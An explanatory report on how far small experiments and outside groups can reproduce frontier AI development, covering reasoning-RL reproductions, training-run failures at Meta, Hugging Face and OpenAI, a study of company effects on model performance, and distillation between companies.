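Zeng and colleagues also learned how to adapt the recipe to weaker models. When they used a stricter version of DeepSeek's format reward, which penalized responses in the wrong format, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed because it often reasoned correctly but could not follow the format. Mistral-7B collapsed on hard problems because it almost never earned a reward. These lessons are useful for small models, but a company with a strong base model may never need them.

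*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, was the most ambitious of the three reproductions. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on about 129,000 problems. The models scored 1.0 percent on AIME at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.5 at 1.5 billion, 17.9 at 7 billion and 48.1 at 32 billion. The largest model matched the 47.0 percent that DeepSeek had reached by applying its own method to the same 32-billion-parameter base. The team released its code, data, settings and trained models.

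Hu and colleagues emphasize that they needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each of their steps used 16 times as many responses. Their 32-billion-parameter model trained for 1,200 steps of 8,192 responses, about 9.8 million in total. DeepSeek's run had a little over 10,000 steps of 512 responses, just over 5 million in total. The reproduction may therefore have used more compute than the original.

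Hu and colleagues also showed that parts of the recipe were optional. They used PPO instead of GRPO, and dropped both the format reward and the penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model. PPO worked well only when they changed the setting λ from its usual value of 0.95 to 1, and DeepSeek found the same in its own comparison of the two algorithms. Without that change, PPO would have looked much worse than GRPO, and a difference in tuning could again have been mistaken for a difference in method.

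### When random rewards also work

Improvement after reinforcement learning does not prove that a model learned from the rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same rewards generally did not help models from other families.

This is surprising because a random reward carries no information about which responses are correct. In one test described in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), each response has a one-half probability of earning a reward, whatever it contains, so the average advantage of a correct response is zero. In another, only wrong answers earn the reward.

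Researchers have proposed two explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the change to contamination, where the test problems or close variants were already in the pretraining text. Training might then make the model more likely to recall an answer it had memorized. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* takes a similar view and traces the change to particular layers of the network. To do this, it counts any question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which partly assumes the conclusion.

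*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to the training algorithm instead. Its experiments used problems that are not in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. When rewards were random, the limit on how far each update can move the model's probabilities mainly affected how varied its responses were. If a model's most common approach to a problem is already good, making its responses less varied could raise its score without teaching it anything new. Both effects could occur together, and both depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

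The finding casts most doubt on reproductions that used only Qwen models, but it does not account for all the gains. Zeng and colleagues also improved models from other families. In Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses that checked or reconsidered earlier work rose from almost zero to about 50 percent. Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 percent on the 2024 AIME and 36.0 percent on the 2025 exam, which took place after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5. The 2025 score is far too high for memorized answers to explain.

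The misleading result and its correction both came from small experiments. Researchers can detect the problem without a large model by repeating a run at the same size with random rewards or with a base model from another family.

### Distillation worked better at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1's training had produced, and trained smaller open models to imitate them. The table compares the results, in percent, of two models with the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base.

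| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 on the AIME, above both 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning. Distillation required little compute. By DeepSeek's figures, the training examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and the models trained on them two or three times. Training the 7-billion-parameter model therefore took roughly 4 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about as much as three to five of the 1-billion-parameter runs.

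Outsiders who only want a good small reasoning model should therefore distill a stronger one, and companies trying to catch up with a rival can do the same. But someone must first train the stronger model, and the small model's high score does not show that its makers could have discovered the method. DeepSeek expected that going beyond existing abilities would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

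### ScaleRL: predicting the rest of a run

The small reproductions showed that the recipe worked, but not which version of it would work best with much more compute. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, studied that question in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and called their final recipe ScaleRL.

For most of the experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and kept 1,000 problems aside for testing. The share that the model solved followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased:

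R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of test attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R0 is the share before training. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Researchers usually fit pretraining loss with a power law instead, because it isn't capped at 100 percent the way a success rate is.

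A recipe's ceiling and its speed have to be measured separately, because the recipe that leads early can have the lower ceiling. Suppose, as an invented example, that two recipes start at 20 percent and both have B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 50 percent and gets halfway from its start to that ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60 percent but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 44 percent to 32. The second overtakes it at about 4,800 GPU-hours and leads by 59 percent to 50 after 16,000.

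Khatri and colleagues found that smaller batches performed better early in training but reached a lower performance ceiling. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but improved the final result. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates, also raised the ceiling considerably.

A numerical correction also raised the ceiling, from 52 to 61 percent. Reinforcement learning systems often use one program to generate responses and another to train the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer reduced this mismatch. Other choices mostly affected speed. For example, letting the two programs work continuously reduced the time that chips sat idle but hardly changed the ceiling.

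These effects depended on the rest of the recipe. When the team removed one component at a time from the finished version, most variants reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Removing the numerical correction made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the correction still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model, so a group that tested it only on the smaller model might have left it out.

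The team also used the first part of a run to predict the rest. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For the mixture of experts, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. This is useful for deciding which runs to continue, but the extrapolation covers only a factor of two or three, compared with 300 for Marin's forecast of pretraining loss. Because each fit predicts the later part of the same run, it does not show that a small model can forecast a large one. Khatri and colleagues leave laws that cover model size and pretraining compute to future work.

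The forecasts also work only for stable recipes, and some of the designs the team tried became unstable after about 4,000 hours. The curves show performance only on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. With small batches, the model kept improving on those problems while its scores on other benchmarks stopped rising.

Khatri and colleagues left partly open how to divide sampling between more problems and more responses to each. The split made little difference at the batch sizes they compared, though they thought it might matter more at larger ones. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) continues this line of work on how to scale sampling compute.

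Few outsiders could carry out such a study. It took about four times as many GPU-hours as training R1-Zero, on newer and faster chips. Even the team's shorter comparisons used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and its fits usually excluded the first 1,500 because early results were unreliable. At $2 per GPU-hour, TinyZero's $30 would buy 15 GPU-hours. Experiments of that size can show that a method works, but probably not which version has the higher performance ceiling.

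### What knowing the answer was worth

Other researchers learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, that the gains were large and that more compute would increase them. This narrowed the search considerably and gave them good reason to keep going after a failure like DeepSeek's with its first two small models.

It is harder to say how much the announcement of o1 helped DeepSeek. The company was already using GRPO to improve mathematical reasoning in early 2024, so it might have developed R1 without o1, though perhaps later. DeepSeek also had to find out for itself which approaches to avoid. It tried scoring each step of the reasoning with a learned model and searching through a tree of possible steps, but neither worked well enough at scale. It published those failures along with the method that worked, which saved later groups much of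 the trial and error.

The later groups depended on earlier work. They had the algorithm, many of the settings and proof that the method worked, and they all started from base models that companies had already pretrained. Pretraining R1-Zero's base model took as much compute as about 27,000 of the 1-billion-parameter runs. Without open-weight models, an outsider would have had to pay for pretraining before spending $30 on reinforcement learning.

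Base models may also contain some of what other companies have learned. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. But its reinforcement learning also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released a month before o1. This shows that a base model did not need to have seen o1's reasoning, though Qwen2-Math-7B may have learned from earlier models.

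The reproductions also recovered only part of the original result. The best solved 48 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 74 percent for o1. By the time Khatri and colleagues published their study, OpenAI had increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3.

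## Carrying out a large run: faults that small tests did not show

The groups that reproduced DeepSeek's reasoning result never had to keep a pretraining run going for weeks on hundreds or thousands of chips. Doing that takes separate practical know-how. Teams have rarely published complete logbooks of their runs, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models. The report's example of a published logbook is the one Meta released in 2022 for its OPT-175B model.

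### Meta's logbook of OPT-175B

Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and let other researchers study the result. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes on a talk about the project by Susan Zhang of Meta. Five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months and calculated that training would take 33 days without interruptions. They had about ten false starts in the first month, during which they found a fault in the code that split the model across chips.

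Training then lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates that the run was making progress for only 52 to 59 percent of that time. (Glenn Lockwood is an engineer who later worked on AI training clusters at Microsoft.)

Hardware failures caused many of the interruptions. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines taken out of service. It also estimates more than 70 automatic restarts, bringing the total to nearly two a day. The chips work in step, so a failure in one machine stops them all, and training has to resume from the last checkpoint.

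The failure rate rises in proportion to the number of machines. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a course taught at Argonne National Laboratory, gives a rule of thumb that one machine fails about once a year. At that rate, a job on 16,000 machines would fail about 44 times a day, and a job on 60 machines would fail about once every six days. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week while training an open model with 65 billion parameters on 60 machines. OPT-175B would have needed about 124 machines with eight chips each, which by the same rule would fail about 20 times in two months, so Meta's hardware was much less reliable than the rule predicts. A researcher testing on a single machine might not see a failure for a year.

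The loss also diverged repeatedly, shooting up instead of falling. The engineers usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They noticed that around the time the loss diverged, the numbers in the network's last layer jumped in size and a scaling factor collapsed to zero. The program multiplied the loss by this factor because the 16-bit number format it used cannot represent very small gradients, and it reduced the factor whenever the results became too big. The engineers therefore looked for restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the numbers in the last layer would shrink.

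Early in the run, they also lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they went back to AdamW. Switching to a newer version of the training software made the run faster and more stable.

Small tests did prevent some of this trouble. In runs with 1.3 billion parameters, certain text sources made sudden jumps in the gradient more likely, so the team left those sources out. A related model with 66 billion parameters was even less stable than the one with 175 billion, so instability did not simply increase with size. Zhang said that many of the stability problems were hard to reproduce in smaller runs. In 2023, after OPT-175B was trained, Wortsman and colleagues showed that small models can reproduce some instabilities at high learning rates.

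The number format may have been an avoidable problem. According to Teague, the team had overlooked bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which covers a much wider range of values. An audience member said the format Meta used was known to be unstable in some cases. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, Dwarkesh repeats a rumor that GPT-4's training also went badly at first because OpenAI used the same format to add up results from different chips.

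### Why Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a more recent run in similar detail. The company, which hosts and develops open models, trained the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens. The run took nearly a month on 384 chips and used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, one five-hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP frontier run.

The company's main test runs used the full 3-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens, a little under 1 percent of the planned training. Four problems still appeared after the full run began.

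| Symptom | Cause | What differed from the test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training slowed sharply within hours | Shared storage was too full to keep the 24-terabyte dataset at hand | The tests used smaller parts of the dataset |
| Sudden slowdowns continued | The program that loads the data built an index that grew with the number of steps | The full run had about 100 times as many steps |
| The loss became noisier | The replacement program read long files in order, so one poor file could fill a batch | Hugging Face had just switched to this program |
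| Benchmark scores lagged | The two chips sharing each copy of the model used the same random seed | Nothing, because the tests had the same fault |

The last problem became apparent only after about a trillion tokens of training. SmolLM3 was too large to train on one chip, so the software split its weight matrices between two chips, a technique called tensor parallelism. Each chip filled its half with random starting numbers generated from a seed, a number that determines the random sequence. Both chips used the same seed, so their halves started with the same numbers. Parts of a network that start as copies of each other do the same calculation and tend to receive the same adjustments, which wastes some of the model's capacity.

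SmolLM3's loss was still falling and looked normal. The team noticed the fault because it had saved checkpoints from SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion parameters, and could compare the two models at the same stage of training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it was larger and had better data. The team had already tested nearly every other change from SmolLM2, so it suspected tensor parallelism, which splits a model's layers across chips. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's design and data twice, once split across two chips and once not, and the split version was clearly worse. The team fixed the code by giving each chip its own random seed, within a day of noticing the gap.

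Hugging Face then restarted the training from scratch. The abandoned training on a trillion tokens had used about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as 150 of the 1-billion-parameter runs. But the team judged that continuing would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 with almost twice the compute.

Some faults appear only in long runs. Microsoft AI, for example, saw its ranking of data mixes flip midway through training. The seed fault, however, was present from the first step of every test. The tests compared versions of SmolLM3 with each other, and since every version had the fault, the rankings still made sense. To find it, the team needed to compare against a model that wasn't split across chips, and only a smaller model could fit on one chip. A small experiment could therefore have found this fault before launch.

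The same is true of the growing index. The team reproduced those slowdowns on a single machine, so a short test there, configured for the full number of steps, would probably have revealed them. The storage problem would have been harder to catch because it depended on the whole dataset and on how much space other teams were using.

### The bug in GPT-4.5's training

OpenAI could afford much larger tests, but these tests did not reveal every fault either. In April 2025 it published a discussion in which staff described training GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes them as saying they first made "a number of very large de-risking runs". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the discussion, adds that preparation began about a year before the main run and included checks on whether each new feature would still help at larger scale.

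Although hundreds of people worked on the project, OpenAI started the run with known problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. Early in the run, the estimated time to completion was around two years, and it fell as engineers fixed problems. The model also needed more chips than any one cluster had, so OpenAI spread the training over several clusters.

During the run, the team saw several symptoms that seemed unrelated. Staff voted on the likely cause, and the correct explanation, a bug in PyTorch's function for adding up numbers, got the fewest votes. OpenAI used its own code for most calculations but used PyTorch for a few unusual cases, one of which triggered the bug. Correcting one line eliminated all the symptoms.

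The staff also described a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to ignore. Faults this rare are hard to catch in a smaller test. As an invented example, suppose a run on 100,000 chips hits a fault once in 1,000 steps, and every chip is equally likely to trigger it. A test on 1,000 chips would hit it about once in 100,000 steps, and might well end before then.

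OpenAI staff estimated that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the improved system could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability. Most of the original effort had apparently gone into finding out what to do and building the tools. But those five to ten people would work inside OpenAI, with its code, data, chips and monitoring systems, and could ask colleagues who had trained GPT-4 the first time. The estimate is therefore much better evidence of how easily a company can repeat its own work than of how easily an outsider could.

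### How know-how reaches other groups

Sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people have but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser and found that none succeeded using written sources without personal contact with people who knew how. But anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

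Some of the skill in a large training run looks tacit in this sense. OpenAI's staff said that when a run seemed to be going badly, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Someone has to decide from noisy charts whether to stop a run on thousands of chips, and people can learn only part of that judgment from a manual.

Much of the rest is now public. Foreman's course teaches what to do when a machine fails, and free software does most of it automatically. The software reserves ten spare machines for a job on 512. If the job produces no output for half an hour, the software stops it, replaces a machine and restarts the job. One evening in May 2026, a job stopped making progress without any error message, and the software restarted it with nobody watching. In 2021, Meta's engineers handled many such failures by hand. When Meta later trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, its systems recovered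 automatically from 99 percent of 419 failures in 54 days.

With shared software, later users also don't have to rediscover faults that somebody has already fixed, such as a summation bug in PyTorch or a faulty seed in a public training program. Hugging Face likewise recommends starting from a proven design because other teams have already found its weak points. It estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3.

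These resources do not cover everything. An Argonne attempt to train an 80-billion-parameter model broke down at step 5, 9 or 14, depending on the optimizer, even though the team had first searched for a safe learning rate. Foreman blames the number format at that model's width, and lists optimizer stability among the things a team has to work out again for each new setup.

Hiring can pass on some of what documents leave out. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws partly on private conversations with leaders at the companies, says that the best employees hold much of the know-how and that core training teams stay small. A competitor could therefore gain a lot by hiring a few of these employees, though it would not get their old employer's code and test results. The same article estimates that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources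 of repeating well-documented work.

The knowledge also goes out of date. According to Deciphr AI's notes, new types of hardware fail often at first and become more reliable as engineers learn to use them. TIMEWELL, another account of the OpenAI discussion, reports that OpenAI encounters kinds of failure that the manufacturers have never seen. Nobody can write a guide to those in advance, so the companies that first use new hardware at the largest scale will keep some advantage. The barrier is lower further from the frontier, where even a project as young as Marin could complete its 535-billion-parameter run.

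### Are the largest runs still necessary?

*AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) argues that good models no longer require the largest runs. If so, outsiders need less of this knowledge. Lockwood supported the training of a massive model while at Microsoft and considers the results disappointing given the effort. Specialists had to watch such runs around the clock, and the new hardware produced errors nobody had seen before. GPT-4.5 cost about 15 times as much per input token as GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon began to withdraw it. OpenAI's first reasoning model was much more successful, and Lockwood infers that the company trained it on a smaller, older machine.

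Lockwood also has data on about two dozen production runs, which suggest that developers now prefer to train medium-sized models for hours or days. If a short run fails, they lose little and can start again, so they need less skill at rescuing a run. On this view, companies are still building giant clusters mainly because they committed to them years ago.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* gives this argument some support. It estimates that reasoning techniques made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. But Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again. Lockwood's case also relies on indirect evidence about the machine behind the reasoning model, and Lockwood describes the talk as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion.

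Shortening a run by using more chips doesn't avoid hardware failures. Ten times as many chips running for a tenth of the time will have about the same expected number of failures, only closer together. Training smaller models would reduce that number, but Hugging Face still had to restart the training of SmolLM3, which had only 3 billion parameters.

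## How much of a model's performance is particular to one company: a study of 809 models

Each of the eight cases was about whether smaller runs could have revealed one particular lesson. Another approach is to compare finished models from many companies. If a company holds valuable secrets, its models should score higher than other companies' models trained with the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

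### How the study separates compute from company

The team compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, after correcting them for lucky guesses. It converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), which are zero at a score of 50 percent. It then fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period effect + company effect + remainder

where C is training compute, calculated as 6ND. The period effect is one number for all models released in the same part of the study, which the team divided into three periods. It is meant to capture methods that spread through the whole field. The company effect is one number for all of a company's models. The remainder is whatever the other terms fail to explain about a single model.

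The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Any other effect of size e is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/0.79). By this conversion, shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last. In the estimates, all of that gain came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, so the period effects are probably a crude measure of shared progress.

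Large companies tend to train large models, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from the company. The team used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory. Suppose compute alone explains 40 percent of the variation in scores, company alone explains 30 percent, and the two together explain 50 percent. Compute adds 40 points if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, so it is assigned the average, 30. Company adds 30 points if it is counted first and 10 if it is counted second, so it is assigned 20. With three factors, the method averages over all six orders.

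Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, and 47 percent was specific to individual models. That leaves about 21 percent for period and company effects together. In narrower samples, company effects explained up to 34 percent.

### The size of the company effects

The table converts the company effects into compute. A factor of 10 means small developers, the comparison group, would need ten times as much compute to reach the same score. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors, with the coefficient of 0.79 treated as exact.

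| Company | Equivalent compute factor | Rough 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to be useful, because these companies publish little about their training and the data contain only a few models from each. OpenAI, for example, could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficient. The study gives good evidence that companies differ, but almost none about these three, whose secrets matter most here.

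Even the estimates that look precise depend on which models are in the sample. Nvidia comes first in the table, but it came last when the team looked only at the larger half of the major developers' models. By the study's own conversion, Nvidia would then have needed more than 20,000 times as much compute as any of the others to reach the same score, which is not believable as a measure of technique.

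Models from the same company also differed a great deal in efficiency. After the team adjusted for compute, period and company, a model at the 90th percentile was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of this gap may come from specialization, since a model tuned for one kind of work can do poorly on a general exam. But the gap also suggests that a company does not use a single recipe for all its models.

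### Does scale explain the frontier?

The study's best-known result is that scale explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. It comes from comparing the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or by 2.5 in log-odds. The team estimated that compute had grown about 5,000-fold, which should have added 2.9 according to the regression. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. These gains were partly offset because GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

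This result depends heavily on the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not published. The team used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's later model Grok 4. Anthropic has said that public estimates of its models' compute are usually too high. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, scale would account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points. The effect of compute was also weaker among larger models, with a coefficient of 0.47. With both that coefficient and the lower compute figure, scale would explain only about half of the improvement.

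The team repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from this source, and reports that scale still dominated. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with a corrected score of 73.2 percent. But the study puts its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which assumes that all 671 billion parameters process every token. Only 37 billion parameters process each token, so the true figure is about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. With the study's coefficient, a fourfold increase adds about 0.5 in log-odds, while the actual improvement over Llama 2 70B was 1.8. Scale would then explain only about a quarter of the improvement. This is a rough estimate, because correcting every mixture of experts in the data would also change the coefficient, but the check does not support the claim that scale dominated.

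The same error makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. For a model like V3, counting only the active parameters would raise the estimated efficiency about 18-fold.

Away from the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found that company technique mattered more. They tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 percent. The compute required fell about 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with company technique and shared progress contributing about equally. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original, a method it has published. The study counts only the compute for the last step, so part of Nvidia's apparent advantage comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model.

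### What a company effect contains

The company effect is a poor measure of secrecy even when the compute figures are right. Mertens and colleagues list data, fine-tuning, teacher models and good engineering among its possible causes. A company can be better at all of these without knowing anything that others don't, for example by paying for better data or hiring more careful engineers.

Companies can also tune their models for a benchmark. When the team repeated the study on a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. The team suggests that some developers targeted mathematics.

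But the company effect would miss some secrets, wholly or partly. It is fixed over the whole study period, so a method that a company discovered halfway through would fall partly into the remainder. Know-how about large runs would count as scale, since a company that cannot keep thousands of chips working does not finish the run. The regression also assumes that compute helps every company equally. If one company had a method whose advantage grew with compute, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, the regression could credit much of that advantage to compute. The team found no clear sign that the benefit of compute had changed over time, but it had too few models to run the same check for each company.

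The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the team had no figures for how much compute these models use when answering questions. When the team added ten of them, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, so they miss most of the period in which companies put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

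### How soon others match a frontier model

Companies have recently needed only a few months to match another company's models, which suggests that the knowledge behind those models is not hard to obtain. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

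These numbers depend on when companies happen to release models. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not change in November, but by December 3 the delay had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had overtaken it. An average is more reliable, and Epoch AI estimates that the average delay since January 2026 is four months on its capabilities index.

The delay also depends on the ability measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a delay of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a delay of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark, so the private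 figure may be closer to the real delay. All of these delays start from a public release, but Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Compute alone does not explain how the followers keep up. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-5's 150. The same data list Kimi K2.5's training compute as 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eleventh of a speculative estimate for GPT-5. If that estimate is roughly right, Moonshot made up for a large difference in compute with something else.

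Independent research could explain Moonshot's short delay, but Moonshot could also have learned the methods from papers or former employees, or trained on another company's answers. Equal scores don't show that two companies use the same methods. Moonshot's run was also about 48,000 times as large as a 1-billion-parameter experiment, so its success is weak evidence of what a university group could rediscover.

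The delay limits how much a follower can copy from a released model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that a new training run takes about three months. A follower that matches a model after 64 days therefore probably started pretraining before that model was public, and could have learned from it only in the later stages of training. It must have already known most of what it needed, from its own work or from earlier leaks and publications.

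### Papers, staff and rumors

Publication is the easiest route to trace. Companies published the transformer, the Chinchilla correction, GRPO and the repairs to Muon, so anyone could use them. Even a partial description can be enough to start from. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew the outline of its design but not the details of the architecture or training. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, the team built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much compute. DeepMind's full paper came out on the same day as the team's.

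This is one of the better examples of outsiders recovering an undisclosed method. They recovered most of the performance, and the unpublished details may account for the missing ten points.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they talk to friends at other companies. It is hard to measure how much knowledge spreads this way. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. If the rumor is true, Anthropic probably had most of the parts already and mainly learned that the approach worked. Some transfers are illegal. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

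These routes do not particularly favor companies that are behind. A leading company can read its rivals' papers as easily as they can read its papers, and it can usually offer researchers higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Copying has not removed the need for experiments either. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from others, they would presumably experiment less.

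### Distillation between companies

A company can also distill a rival's model, copying what it does without finding out how the rival trained it. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. They called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

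China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The agencies did not estimate how much of any model's ability came from distillation, and some of their details conflict. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they gave. The accusation may still be true, but the document is weak evidence about what made the original R1 work.

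People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common in Chinese industry, but not how much it contributed. Measuring that would take something like training the same model with and without the American models' answers.

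Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That would be less than 1 percent of the text Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. But a few billion tokens were enough to teach R1's style of reasoning to much smaller models, so 100 billion could matter a great deal in later training.

How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. In Epoch AI's analysis of models distilled from R1, distillation saved several-fold in pretraining compute on graduate-level science questions and far more on mathematics. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which is too little to offset a rival's tenfold advantage in compute. In its view, the other routes help even less because the leading companies benefit from them too. It therefore thinks that companies with a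 tenth of the compute can stay fairly close to the frontier but probably cannot compete at it unless they find a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It describes its evidence as patchy.

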